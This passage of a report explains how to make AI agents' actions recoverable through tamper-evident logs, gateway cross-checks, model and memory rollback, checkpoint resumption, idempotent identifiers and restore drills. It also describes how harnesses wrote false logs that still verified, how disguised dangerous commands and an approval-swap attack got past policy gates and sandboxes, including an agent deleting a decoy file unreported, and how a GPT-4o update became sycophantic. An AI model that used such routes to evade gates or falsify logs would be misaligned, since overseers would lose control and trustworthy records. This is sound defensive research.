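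In Zhao's invented example, a signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway lists four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account. The shop can avoid this uncertainty by giving the agent an account that nobody else uses.

For actions that no outsider records, such as internal edits, a tester can check the log by making the agent perform 300 harmless actions, using every known route, including the gateway, the command line and scheduled jobs, and then looking for all 300 in the log. If none are missing, and the planted actions resemble real ones, the log is probably missing less than 1% of actions. (If it were missing 1%, the chance of finding all 300 would be about 5%.) The test doesn't cover routes that the tester hasn't thought of.

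### Entries that were false when written

Dai and colleagues tested whether a hash chain would expose false log entries by adding one to aider, another coding harness, and making aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider calculated the hashes after writing the false entries.

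Careful reading doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers made one subtle change to each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people whether the logs had been altered. The model that best told them apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. People, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% and 10%. Yet the models named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, but in at most 17% when they had only the final code. Logs are therefore very useful for working out what went wrong, but a reader can't reliably tell from a log alone whether it is accurate.

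Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. The researchers' test environment kept its own record of what passed between the harness and the model. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The shop could similarly compare its harness's log with its gateway's.

An accurate log entry can also fail to prove that an action was properly authorized. In another part of Zhao's example, the agent's chat window logs that a user clicked "confirm", but the separate server that grants permissions has no matching permission. The user did click, but company policy required a different approval. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) found a related fault in a real system. The system checked that a person had approved an action but not that the approved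 file was the one about to run, so an attacker could get approval for a harmless script and then swap in another. Two of seven variations on this attack deleted a decoy file, but none did after Jing tied each approval to the file's exact contents.

Log entries about past recoveries also need checking, because "Restore completed at 16:00" may mean only that a program finished without an error. An auditor can pick several recoveries and compare their entries with records kept elsewhere, such as the hosting company's record of the restore and the time of the next successful order.

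### Keeping the log complete under load

Jing's study also contains the most useful measurements of a log in use. Jing tested a system that divides work between four roles: a planner proposes an action, a policy gate allows or refuses it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent isn't supposed to be able to change the gate, its rules or the log.

In the main tests, 98.3% of 117 disguised dangerous commands succeeded when there were no controls. The gate and its related checks reduced this to 30.8%, and adding a simulated operating-system sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. The system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks. Jing then ran 66 of the commands against the real sandbox, and 5 took effect.

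One of those five matters when choosing where to store a log. The real sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace only if the file was on the same drive. The agent deleted a decoy on another drive, and the system reported nothing unusual. A developer who moved the log to a separate drive for safety could have made it easier to destroy. The decoy backup test in the previous section works equally well with a decoy log.

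When the system handled one action at a time, it logged every step of every action. Jing then had several programs write to the log at once:

| Programs writing at once | Entries lost | Entries lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The fix makes programs write entries one at a time and forces each entry onto the disk before the next is written. Writing an entry then takes about 4.5 times as long.

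These losses could leave a recovery incomplete without anyone noticing. If the shop ran eight copies of its agent and lost entries at the highest rate, the log would contain only about 206 of 300 edits, and staff who checked all 206 would believe they had finished. The actual loss could differ, because it depends on how often two copies write at the same moment, and Jing tested only one Windows computer. But a developer who tests logging with one agent and launches with eight has no evidence about the system customers will use, so the test should plant events at the busiest rate the shop expects.

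Some damaged entries remained in the file as half-written lines, which the software skipped without warning when it read the log. A developer can make both kinds of loss visible by numbering every request before writing its entry. If entry 4,017 follows entry 4,015, entry 4,016 is missing. The checker in *aiAuthZ* looks for these gaps and for broken hashes.

Speed is rarely a good reason to avoid a tamper-evident log. Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per entry, compared with 20 for a plain log. About one entry in a hundred took some 30 milliseconds because the system was closing a batch. At 512 bytes an entry, the shop's 10,000 weekly actions would take up about 5 megabytes, not counting the encrypted details. Most of these tests used artificial workloads, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter compared with the time a bank takes to reply.

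Searching the log can become slow, however. In Jing's system, finding the oldest of 50,000 entries took 676 milliseconds, or 228 milliseconds after improvements. The shop would reach that many entries in five weeks. Staff carrying out a recovery could easily wait that long, but a gate that consults the log before every action might need an index.

### Logging duties in law

The EU's AI Act is the main example of a law that requires logs from AI systems. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after release and oversee its operation, and companies must keep them for at least six months.

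These duties don't apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments published in July moved the deadline for high-risk uses listed in the Act from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the deadline is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the EU had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, but the standards on logging were still drafts.

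Compliance with Article 12 will be weak evidence for a reversibility claim. The article doesn't require hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. Article 12 also wouldn't cover most agents like the shop's, since ordinary customer service is unlikely to count as high-risk.

After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 experts from 13 countries set out a fuller version of auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. It means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent did, both during a task and afterwards. The experts ask developers to log inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and ask the companies that deploy agents to protect those logs from tampering. They also see regulators converging on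 logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions, which is more than Article 12 requires.

Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. This seems a small loss for recovery, because staff have to undo what the agent did, whatever its reasoning. The reasoning would be more useful for finding the cause.

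A log that leaves out the details of an action has a more serious gap. Zhao points to a draft standard on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical rules. The draft requires tamper-evident records, but its minimum list of fields doesn't include details such as an email's recipient. The shop could meet that minimum with a log of 250 emails and still not know whom to contact about the wrong ones.

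### The privacy cost of a full log

A log detailed enough for recovery contains customers' names, addresses and messages, all in one place. That makes it attractive to thieves, and every copy the shop gives to an outsider adds to the risk.

Agent Flight Recorder reduces the exposure by encrypting the details of each action under a separate key. If an auditor is investigating three actions out of a thousand, the shop can hand over three keys, and the auditor can check those details against the published hashes without seeing the rest. But the system calculates the individual keys from a single batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read every entry in the batch.

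Hashing alone doesn't always hide personal data. There are few enough phone numbers that a computer can hash them all and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop keeps that value secret.

Customers may also ask the shop to delete their data from a log that nobody is supposed to be able to change. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted details and keeps the rest of the entry. The chain still passes verification because its hashes don't cover the encrypted data itself. In Agent Flight Recorder, deleting one customer's key isn't enough, since anyone with the batch key can recalculate it. The shop would have to re-encrypt any other entries it wanted to keep, then destroy the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that this would satisfy European data protection law, because the remaining fields might still identify someone.

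Erasing details can also remove the data needed for an undo. If the shop erases them after 30 days and discovers a wrong postcode on day 40, the log will still record that the agent changed order 5512 but will no longer contain the old postcode. As with backups, the shop should keep the old values for longer than staff take to notice a mistake. To limit the privacy risk, it can log only what staff need to reverse an edit. For a postcode, that means the order number, the old and new values and the time, without the customer's whole conversation with the agent.

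## What rolling back the agent itself restores

The shop's staff can use a good log to find which orders to repair, but the log doesn't stop the agent from making the same mistake on the next order. To prevent that, they usually have to return the agent itself to an earlier state. They may need to switch to an earlier version of the model and its settings, remove bad entries from the agent's memory, or resume an interrupted task from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's working state. Each of these restores different things, and none of them reverses a refund or recalls an email that the shop has already sent.

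### Going back to an earlier version

Restoring the old agent takes more than a copy of the old model, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the software that connects them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) describes what a complete recovery package may need. The right-hand column applies this to the shop.

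| What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The model: its weights, or the supplier's exact version | The supplier has replaced the version the shop wants |
| Prompts and rules | Monday's model runs with Tuesday's faulty refund rules |
| Versions of tools and programming interfaces | The old agent asks for a refund of "40", meaning pounds, from a tool that now counts in pence |
| Feature switches and routing | Half of the customers still reach the new version |
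| The format of the agent's memory | The old agent can't read notes that the new one saved |
| Steps for converting data back | Nobody knows how to reverse a change to the order database |

Lonkar wants recovery to be a tested procedure, not just an instruction to restore the old prompt. The paper is theoretical and includes no test on a working agent, but an auditor could still use the table as a checklist and ask the shop to produce each item for the last version it replaced.

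A model's name may not identify a version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that on 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began returning users to an earlier version on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that by 29 April the company had finished for free users and expected to finish for paying users later that day. Willison (2025), a software developer, notes in a blog post that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A promise to go back to GPT-4o could therefore have referred to any of several versions.

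The rollback couldn't retract replies people had already read or undo what those people had done in response. It also took three days to begin. OpenAI restored free users first, so customers were on different versions for part of 29 April. A shop in that position could sort good actions from bad ones only if its log recorded which version took each action.

Developers can reduce how much they may have to undo by giving a new version to a few users first, which engineers call a canary release. If the shop sent 5% of its customers to the new version, three faulty days would produce about 15 edits, one refund and five emails, instead of 300, 21 and 107. Lonkar recommends deciding in advance what would end the trial and who has the authority to end it. The new version also shouldn't be able to change itself during the trial, because if it did, staff would be watching a different agent from the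 one that passed the tests.

OpenAI could replace the model for everyone because it ran the model on computers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that ability, because every download is a complete copy that works without the developer. A licence might require people to stop using the old weights, but this helps only if they comply. A reversibility claim about a model with published weights can therefore cover the developer's own service, but not the release.

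### Removing what the agent has learned

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a customer's preferences or a better way to handle a return. The agent usually stores these outside the model, so they remain when the version changes. Suppose the shop's agent saved an incorrect note on Monday that customers can keep any item worth less than £60 and still get a refund. Staff notice too many refunds on Thursday, blame Tuesday's update and switch back to Monday's version. The mistaken refunds continue because the older version reads the same note.

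Deleting the note may not be enough either. By Thursday the agent may have included it in a summary of the returns policy, copied it into a saved procedure and shared it with a second agent. *Always-On Agents* lists other places where a deleted record can survive, including search indexes and stored prompts. It cites research in which supposedly forgotten information came back when someone asked about it indirectly or under another name. Some systems "forget" old notes by making them less likely to be retrieved, without deleting them.

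To clean up properly, staff need a record of which notes came from which others. They can then withdraw the original note and everything based on it, and rebuild the parts that are still valid. *Always-On Agents* describes one system that works this way. It needs a complete record, but agents often destroy that information when they condense many notes into one summary. The fallback is to restore the whole memory from before Monday, which would also erase every correct note written since then.

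Users may not know what there is to clean up. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT users, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user asking. Public documentation for assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude Code describes how to view, edit or delete memories, but rarely how to find the other records that came from a memory or the outside actions that relied on it.

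Researchers have paid much more attention to storing and retrieving memories than to undoing them. Of the 435 works surveyed in *Always-On Agents*, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 200 deal with writing it, and 27 offer any rollback. All 27 date from 2025 or later. Between them, they cover reverting the agent's own records, backing out of a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, which is the hardest and rarest of the three. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it took.

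The figure of 27 is approximate. When a second person classified about half of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. An error of that size would still leave the figure far below 269. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly found little evidence, in a separate collection of 683 papers, about repairing records derived from a bad one or about whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. They also point out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than failure. For example, one bad refund proves that a note is influencing the agent, but a later good refund doesn't prove that the influence has gone.

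An auditor could therefore test removal over several sessions. In a test copy of the shop, they would plant a harmless false note, let the agent use and summarise it for a while, and ask staff to remove it. They would then give the agent new tasks that involve the note's subject in different ways and check whether the false information comes back.

### What a checkpoint saves

Checkpoints deal with tasks that stop partway. If an agent has spent two hours on a job and its computer crashes, resuming from a checkpoint saves most of that work. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems that offer checkpoints and found three common recovery boundaries:

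- Some save only what the agent framework manages, such as the conversation and the list of finished steps. (A framework is a software kit for building agents.) LangGraph and CrewAI work this way.
- Others save the files in the agent's project folder. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, and Cline, a coding agent, do this. By default Hermes leaves out any file larger than 10 MB.
- The broadest save a whole virtual computer, including its files, memory and running programs. E2B, which rents out such computers for agents, offers this.

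Even the broadest checkpoint saves only what is inside the virtual computer. Suppose the shop's agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, asks the bank to refund £40 at 10:01, and crashes at 10:02 before saving again. When it resumes from the 10:00 checkpoint, the refund is still on its to-do list. The bank has already paid, but the restored agent has no record of its request, so it asks again.

This is an example of the output commit problem, which distributed computing researchers studied long before AI agents existed. A program can return to any state it has saved, but doing so doesn't take back the messages it has sent since. Before sending a message, it therefore has to ensure that it will never resume from a state with no record of sending it.

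### How often resuming goes wrong

Wu and colleagues measured five ways in which a correctly restored checkpoint can still leave the agent in a bad position. They ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks (1,735 runs). After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and continued from there. The shop examples are invented.

| Failure | Example from the shop | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
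| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a price list, but the file is now an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Restored parts come from different moments | The agent's notes say that it has corrected a file, but the file is from before the correction | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The agent resumes with a list of staff that includes someone who has since left | 11.4% |
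| The agent makes a different choice the second time | It approved a return before the crash and refuses it afterwards | 67.7% |
| The agent forgets an outside effect | The bank has paid a refund that the agent thinks is still to do | 2.3% |

One run could show several failures. AI-based software identified them, and the researchers then checked every run by hand and found few errors in the software's results.

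Wu and colleagues counted a difference if it could make the task fail or change its outcome, whether or not it did any damage, so the 67.2% isn't the share of rollbacks that cause harm. They also picked the checkpoints at random, while a person might choose safer ones. The 2.3% is probably much too low for an agent like the shop's, because most of the test tasks involved local files, databases or a simulated household and so had few outside effects for the agent to forget.

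The results also varied with the recovery boundary. Each framework had 347 runs:

| Framework | What it saves | Something missing | Mismatched moments | Different choice on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework state | 86% | 0% | 66% |
| CrewAI | Framework state | 95% | 0% | 80% |
| Hermes | Project files | 73% | 69% | 63% |
| Cline | Project files | 82% | 72% | 79% |
| E2B | Virtual computer | 0% | 0% | 50% |

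Wu and colleagues warn against ranking the frameworks by these figures, because each saves checkpoints at different times. But the zeros for E2B make sense, since it saves files and running programs together. Hermes and Cline can restore files to one moment and the conversation to another, which explains their high rates of mismatch. A developer who wants to claim that a task resumes correctly therefore has a good reason to save the computer's whole state. Doing so wouldn't stop the agent from choosing differently on a rerun, as it did in half of the E2B runs, or give the agent any information about what the bank has done.

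Vague wording in the saved state adds to the problem. The researchers found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when the agent read them, most often "now" and "current state". If the shop's agent saves "refund orders delayed as of now" on Monday and resumes on Wednesday, it may refund a different set of customers. Saving the date and the order numbers avoids this.

### Why changing the order doesn't help

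A developer might try to prevent forgotten effects by changing when the agent saves its progress. Wu and colleagues tested 96 small workflows (30 payments, 31 messages and 35 changes to resources) with the agent recording each action either after or before taking it. They interrupted each workflow between the two steps and resumed it from the latest checkpoint.

| Order | Typical failure | Workflows that failed |
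|---|---|---|
| Act, then record | The agent repeats an action it has already taken | 90 of 96 |
| Record, then act | The agent skips an action it never took | 93 of 96 |

These rates are high because the researchers caused every crash at the worst possible moment. In ordinary use, few crashes would fall in that gap. The experiment shows that neither order closes the gap, so a developer can only choose which error to risk. The shop might prefer to risk skipping a refund, since the customer will probably complain and staff can then pay it. For an email about a product recall, sending two copies would be better than sending none.

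Many services try to prevent repeated actions by asking for a unique identifier with each request. If a bank receives the same identifier twice, it recognises the second request as a repeat and doesn't pay again. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *ACRFence* that this protection can fail when an AI model writes the request. They used the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, with a simulated bank that rejected repeated identifiers. All ten trials in which they restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate transaction, and none of the ten trials without a restore did.

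The protection failed because the restored agent generated a new identifier, so the bank treated the repeated request as new. An ordinary program usually repeats a request exactly, but a language model may word it differently each time. Setting the model to always choose the most likely next word doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word is most likely.

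Ten trials with one model is a small sample, but if the true rate of duplicates were below 74%, the chance of getting duplicates in all ten would be less than 5%. The rate for other models and banks could be quite different. Zheng and colleagues also found user reports or documentation of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks and coding tools they surveyed. Google, for example, warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session can't undo external effects.

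### Whether frameworks keep their promises

A developer may cite a framework's documentation as evidence that tasks resume safely. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested whether five frameworks behave as they should. The tests used no language model, so any failure came from the framework and not from an unpredictable agent. Khan proposes six properties that a framework should have:

1. The task continues from the last saved point.
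2. Each outside effect happens at most once.
3. If someone deliberately tries different answers to the same question, each answer leads to its own outcome.
4. The framework refuses to save invalid data.
5. Each approval counts only once.
6. The same saved records always lead to the same decision about what to repeat.

No two frameworks had the same pattern of results. According to its documentation, CrewAI resumes "without re-running completed work", but Khan found that it repeated finished steps that had outside effects. LangGraph avoided repeating work after a planned pause but repeated it after a crash. The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation openly states that steps are repeated and tells developers to make sure that this does no harm. If the shop moved its refund process to another framework, it could therefore start paying people twice without any error message.

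When several programs resumed the same paused task at once, an approved action could run more than once. At the shop, for example, a manager might approve one refund and two servers might both pick up the approval. In 36 of Khan's 40 test set-ups, every program carried out the approved action, so ten programs would have issued ten refunds. In the other four, at least 93% of the programs did. Khan also wrote a fix that makes each program claim the approval in a shared database before it does anything else, and only the first to claim it can proceed.

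These results apply to particular releases. Khan found two LangGraph faults in all five releases tested, but two others that users had reported in earlier releases no longer appeared in the latest. A safety case that relies on a framework should name the release, and someone should repeat the tests after each upgrade. The developer should also test real crashes, since a framework that handles planned pauses well may still repeat work when its computer loses power.

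### Making a repeated request harmless

The most useful remedy for duplicate refunds is to take the identifier out of the model's hands and combine it with a durable record of each effect. In the shop, the gateway that logs the agent's requests could do this in four steps:

1. Ordinary code builds an identifier from the return and the step, such as "return-5512-refund-1".
2. The gateway records the identifier and the amount as "about to send", in off-agent storage.
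3. It sends the request to the bank with that identifier.
4. When the bank replies, the gateway adds the result to its record.

If the agent resumes from an old checkpoint and requests the refund again, the code produces the same identifier. If the gateway already has a result, it returns that result without contacting the bank. If the gateway has recorded only "about to send", it repeats the request to the bank with the same identifier. The bank then either pays for the first time or reports that it has already paid. This closes the gap that changing the order of acting and recording could not.

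A stable identifier prevents a second refund only if the bank recognises repeated identifiers for as long as the shop might retry. If the mail provider doesn't recognise them, staff have to check whether an email went out or accept the risk of sending it twice. The gateway's record also has to be outside the agent's recovery boundary, or a restore would erase the evidence that the refund had happened. A stable identifier doesn't help if the first refund went to the wrong customer.

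The agent may also make a different request after a crash. For example, it might ask for £40 before the crash and £45 afterwards, with the same identifier, because it found a mistake or just calculated differently. Zheng and colleagues propose a tool, ACRFence, that would use a second AI model to compare the new request with the recorded one. If the two meant the same thing, the tool would return the old result. If they differed in substance, it would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They haven't built or tested the tool, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. For refunds, a simple rule that compares the customer and the amount would be easier to check.

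Approvals need similar protection. If a manager approves one refund, and the agent issues it and then returns to a checkpoint from just after the approval, the agent has the approval again and no memory of using it. A server that only checks whether the approval is genuine will accept it a second time, as happened in both of Zheng and colleagues' trials. When the server kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every reuse.

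That list has to remain intact after a recovery too. A user of Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys, reported that a single-use token reappeared after someone restored the database from a snapshot. If the shop keeps its list of used approvals in the same database as its orders, restoring last night's backup would make the approvals used today valid again. The shop should keep the list elsewhere or cancel every outstanding approval after a restore.

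### When part of a task can go back on its own

So far, the agent has resumed a whole task. A developer may prefer to roll back only the step that failed and keep the rest. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this goes wrong. An agent checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times. It then picks one and sends the invitations. One of the calendars later turns out to have been out of date. The software can easily rerun the first step, but the new list of times may not include the one in the invitations.

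DART is a recovery system that checks whether a rollback makes sense before carrying it out. A point in the task is a valid place to return to only if it meets four conditions. The examples of failure are from the shop.

| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Decidable | The software can identify exactly which step failed | Two refunds to one customer are in progress, and the error gives only the customer's name |
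| Closed | The step had reached a complete result that it could hand on | The agent had chosen the order but not the amount |
| Separable | Going back repeats only that step | The only checkpoint is from before 12 other customers' returns |
| Controllable | The shop's rules allow staff to roll back the step's effects | The step has already sent an email |

DART then checks whether a later step has used the failed step's result and whether that later step's own work is final. If both are true, DART blocks the rollback. In the calendar example, it would find that the invitations depend on the old list. When DART can't find a valid point to roll back to, it reruns the whole task.

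The researchers tested DART on navigation, form-filling and fault-diagnosis tasks in which some later work was already final. Returning to the start of the failed step never led to recovery, while DART succeeded in every case. In one form-filling comparison, DART repeated one action, rerunning the whole task repeated about 25, and LangGraph's own checkpoints failed. In a separate review of 47 recovery decisions, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12, and the researchers judged all 47 decisions correct. But with only 35 allowed rollbacks, the true rate of unsafe ones could still be as high as about 8%.

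DART responds only to failures that produce a visible sign, such as an error message or a missing input. A wrong postcode produces neither, so DART wouldn't act on it. People also have to define in advance the steps, what each step uses, and which effects staff may roll back. If they forget to record that the confirmation email depends on the refund amount, DART may allow a rollback that leaves the customer with a false confirmation. An auditor assessing a reversibility claim should therefore compare these definitions with the developer's inventory of external effects.

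The experiments with interrupted payments show that its fallback, rerunning the whole task, isn't always safe for an agent that acts on the outside world, although Yang and colleagues say it is. Rerunning a whole return would issue the refund and send the email again, unless the bank and the mail provider recognised the repeated requests. For tasks like that, the shop would do better to stop and ask a member of staff.

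## Testing recovery with restore drills

An organisation's staff may be unable to carry out a working recovery even if they have sound backups, a trustworthy log and a saved copy of the old agent. The most direct way to find out whether they can is a restore drill, a planned test in which people carry out a recovery and measure the result.

A Swedish television company recently lost the edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start in November 2026, and found that a backup had failed. On 15 October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a newspaper report that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit, but the part about the agent appears to be wrong. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error, with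 no AI involved. TV4's programme director also said that a backup had failed. Only the raw footage survived, so the series has to be cut again, and the premiere has moved to 2027. The surviving copy had the wrong recovery boundary because it left out months of editing, and the company would have been in the same position if an agent had deleted the edit.

Such failures may be common. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* (Wilson, 2026) cites a 2024 Backblaze report that almost 20% of backups fail to restore completely. Backblaze sells backups, so the figure deserves some caution, but even a 5% failure rate would matter to a shop with one copy of its orders.

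### A drill step by step

The shop should run its drill on a test copy of its systems, connected to a bank's test service and a mail server that delivers nothing. Otherwise the recovery itself could send customers real emails. A drill might go like this:

1. At 9 a.m. a tester takes a backup and records the starting state, including a hash of every table and a list of accounts and their permissions.
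2. The agent handles a realistic set of customer requests.
3. Other people make legitimate changes. Testers acting as customers place orders and correct addresses, and they carry on after the error in the next step.
4. At noon the tester introduces a known error. In this example it blanks the delivery addresses on 40 old orders and creates an administrator login that nobody asked for. The tester keeps an exact list, which the recovery staff don't see.
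5. Once they notice the error, the staff who would normally be on duty recover from it using only the written procedure.
6. The tester measures the result.

The legitimate changes have to continue after the error, as they do in a real shop. If everyone stopped work at noon, loading an old backup would erase less legitimate work than it does in practice.

To judge the result, the tester needs to know what the database would look like after a perfect recovery. They can find out by applying the same legitimate changes, without the error, to a second copy. They should replay the agent's recorded edits instead of running the agent again, because it may make different choices. If the recovered database matches the second copy, it meets the strict standard that Korth and colleagues set for compensation. A drill is one of the few occasions when anybody can check this, because the tester knows exactly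 what the error was.

Wilson suggests having the newest member of the team carry out the checklist without help, on a test copy they can safely break. Each place where they get stuck is a gap in the instructions or the tools. An expert would fill those gaps from memory, perhaps without noticing, which is a problem if the expert is on holiday when the agent damages the orders. Wilson also recommends keeping the plan in at least two places that can't fail together, because nobody can follow it if the only copy is on the server that failed.

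Staff should also run the restore a second time. In a real emergency they may have to start again after an interruption, and a procedure that works once may create duplicates or corrupt data when someone repeats it.

The tester should measure recovery time from when the error occurs and separately record when staff notice it. A team that repairs the orders in an hour has still failed if the parcels left the warehouse before anyone saw the problem. Staff who know that a drill is under way will look harder than usual, which can easily make detection seem faster than it is. If the shop can't run the drill unannounced, the tester could tell staff about the error after a realistic delay, such as three days, and count the result only as evidence about repair.

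A drill can't fully test compensation. It can show that staff are able to identify 21 customers who received wrong refunds and contact them all by the end of the day, but the shop can learn whether those customers would return the money only from real requests.

### Six things to measure

Suppose the shop's staff notice the blank addresses at 3 p.m. By then, people and the agent have made 100 legitimate changes, 50 of them since noon. Two of those 50 changes came from customers who saw a blank address on their order and typed in a new one. The table compares invented results for two ways of recovering.

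| Measure | Load the 9 a.m. backup | Copy the 40 old addresses back |
|---|---|---|
| Equality with the intended state | 100 changes missing | 2 addresses wrong |
| Working service | Shop closed during the restore | Shop open, with 40 orders on hold |
| Later work kept | 0 of 50 changes | 48 of 50 changes |
| Data lost | Six hours of work | Two new addresses |
| Time taken | 3 hours to notice, 50 minutes to restore | 3 hours to notice, 2 hours to repair |
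| Access rights left behind | The extra login still works | The extra login still works |

A report that gave only the recovery time would make restoring the backup look better, although it is the worse choice here. Copying back the addresses does better on most measures, but it overwrites the two addresses that customers had just entered. Neither method removes the extra login, because the backup in this example covers orders but not accounts.

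"Working service" needs its own check because the service can fail even when the database is correct. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) reviews how factories recover from ransomware. A factory may rebuild its servers and still be unable to schedule work, let operators log in or release finished products. The equivalent test for the shop is to place an order, change its address, pay for it and print the courier's label. If the courier's connection uses a key that changed after the backup, the first three steps will succeed and the last will fail.

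Chiu also proposes keeping "proof-of-recovery", records that justify the decision to resume work. For the shop, these would cover which copy staff restored, why they believed it was clean, the state of every login, the results of the checks and any remaining problems. A safety case could cite the records as evidence.

### Undo steps that erased other people's work

Waghmare and Sufi ran small recovery tests that included legitimate later changes. In one set, they edited a text file, sometimes added a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways to remove the first edit: restoring the whole old file, restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since, and merging the versions. The merge compares the saved original with the edited and current versions and tries to remove only the unwanted change.

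| Later edit by someone else | Put the whole file back | Put it back only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| In another paragraph | Erased the later edit | Stopped and kept the later edit | Removed the bad edit and kept the later one |
| On the same line | Erased the later edit | Stopped and kept the later edit | Stopped and kept the later edit |

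They tried each combination on four versions of the file and got the same result every time. Restoring the whole file therefore erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. Stopping is safer, but it leaves the bad edit in place until a person fixes it, so a developer shouldn't count it as a recovery.

The researchers tested Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, and found a fault in a documented undo. Their registry had classed making a commit, or saved version, as exactly restorable because a command called a soft reset reverses it. The reset worked in the ordinary case, but when someone was halfway through merging two lines of work, it brought back the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The result was worse when a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, because the reset removed the colleague's commit from the project's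 history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on the disk.

The most instructive case involved SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. The agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the recovery deleted the table along with the colleague's row. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a tester who compared it with the morning's hashes would have recorded a perfect recovery. For this reason, the shop's drill compares the result with the intended state.

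Values in SQLite were easier to repair safely. A rollback command did nothing because the database had already made the agent's change permanent. Writing back the saved value worked when the command first checked that the row still held the agent's value, and left the row alone if someone had since changed it. The shop could protect its two corrected addresses the same way, by restoring an old address only where the field is still blank.

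The Git and SQLite tests covered 16 scenarios with two sets of text each, and repeating all of them gave identical results. Waghmare and Sufi count these as 16 kinds of test rather than 64 independent ones. They made all the edits in sequence, so the results don't show what happens when a customer changes an order while staff are repairing it.

### The same mistakes on four databases

Kaya and colleagues ran drills on a much larger scale. In the first part of their study, a script with no AI model made 22 typical mistakes, such as deleting a table, changing every row at once or creating a new administrator. It made them on four relational databases: PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. In each set of live records, every fiftieth row was protected, meaning that it was not supposed to be lost. After each mistake, the script tried to recover, then checked whether any protected row was still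 missing or altered.

The researchers varied the agent's permissions and whether a backup existed. When the mistake had done damage, they repeated the recovery ten minutes later. This gave 874 drill runs. The table shows the results for a login with default permissions.

| Database | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | Mistakes that caused it with the vendor's minimum backup |
|---|---|---|
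| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | 0 of 21 |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The minimum backups consisted of a copy of the data and, except on SQLite, a log of later changes that the database could replay up to the moment before the mistake. They undid every loss of protected rows. Kaya and colleagues treat this result as a check that the vendors' instructions work, not as an estimate of how often recovery succeeds. They took each backup just after loading the data, and nobody did any legitimate work between the backup and the mistake, so there was no later work to lose. If there had been, restoring the SQLite copy would have lost all of it, because SQLite had no log to replay.

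The figures without a backup may slightly understate how much MySQL can recover. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each test. A real server with its full history in the log might have recovered more.

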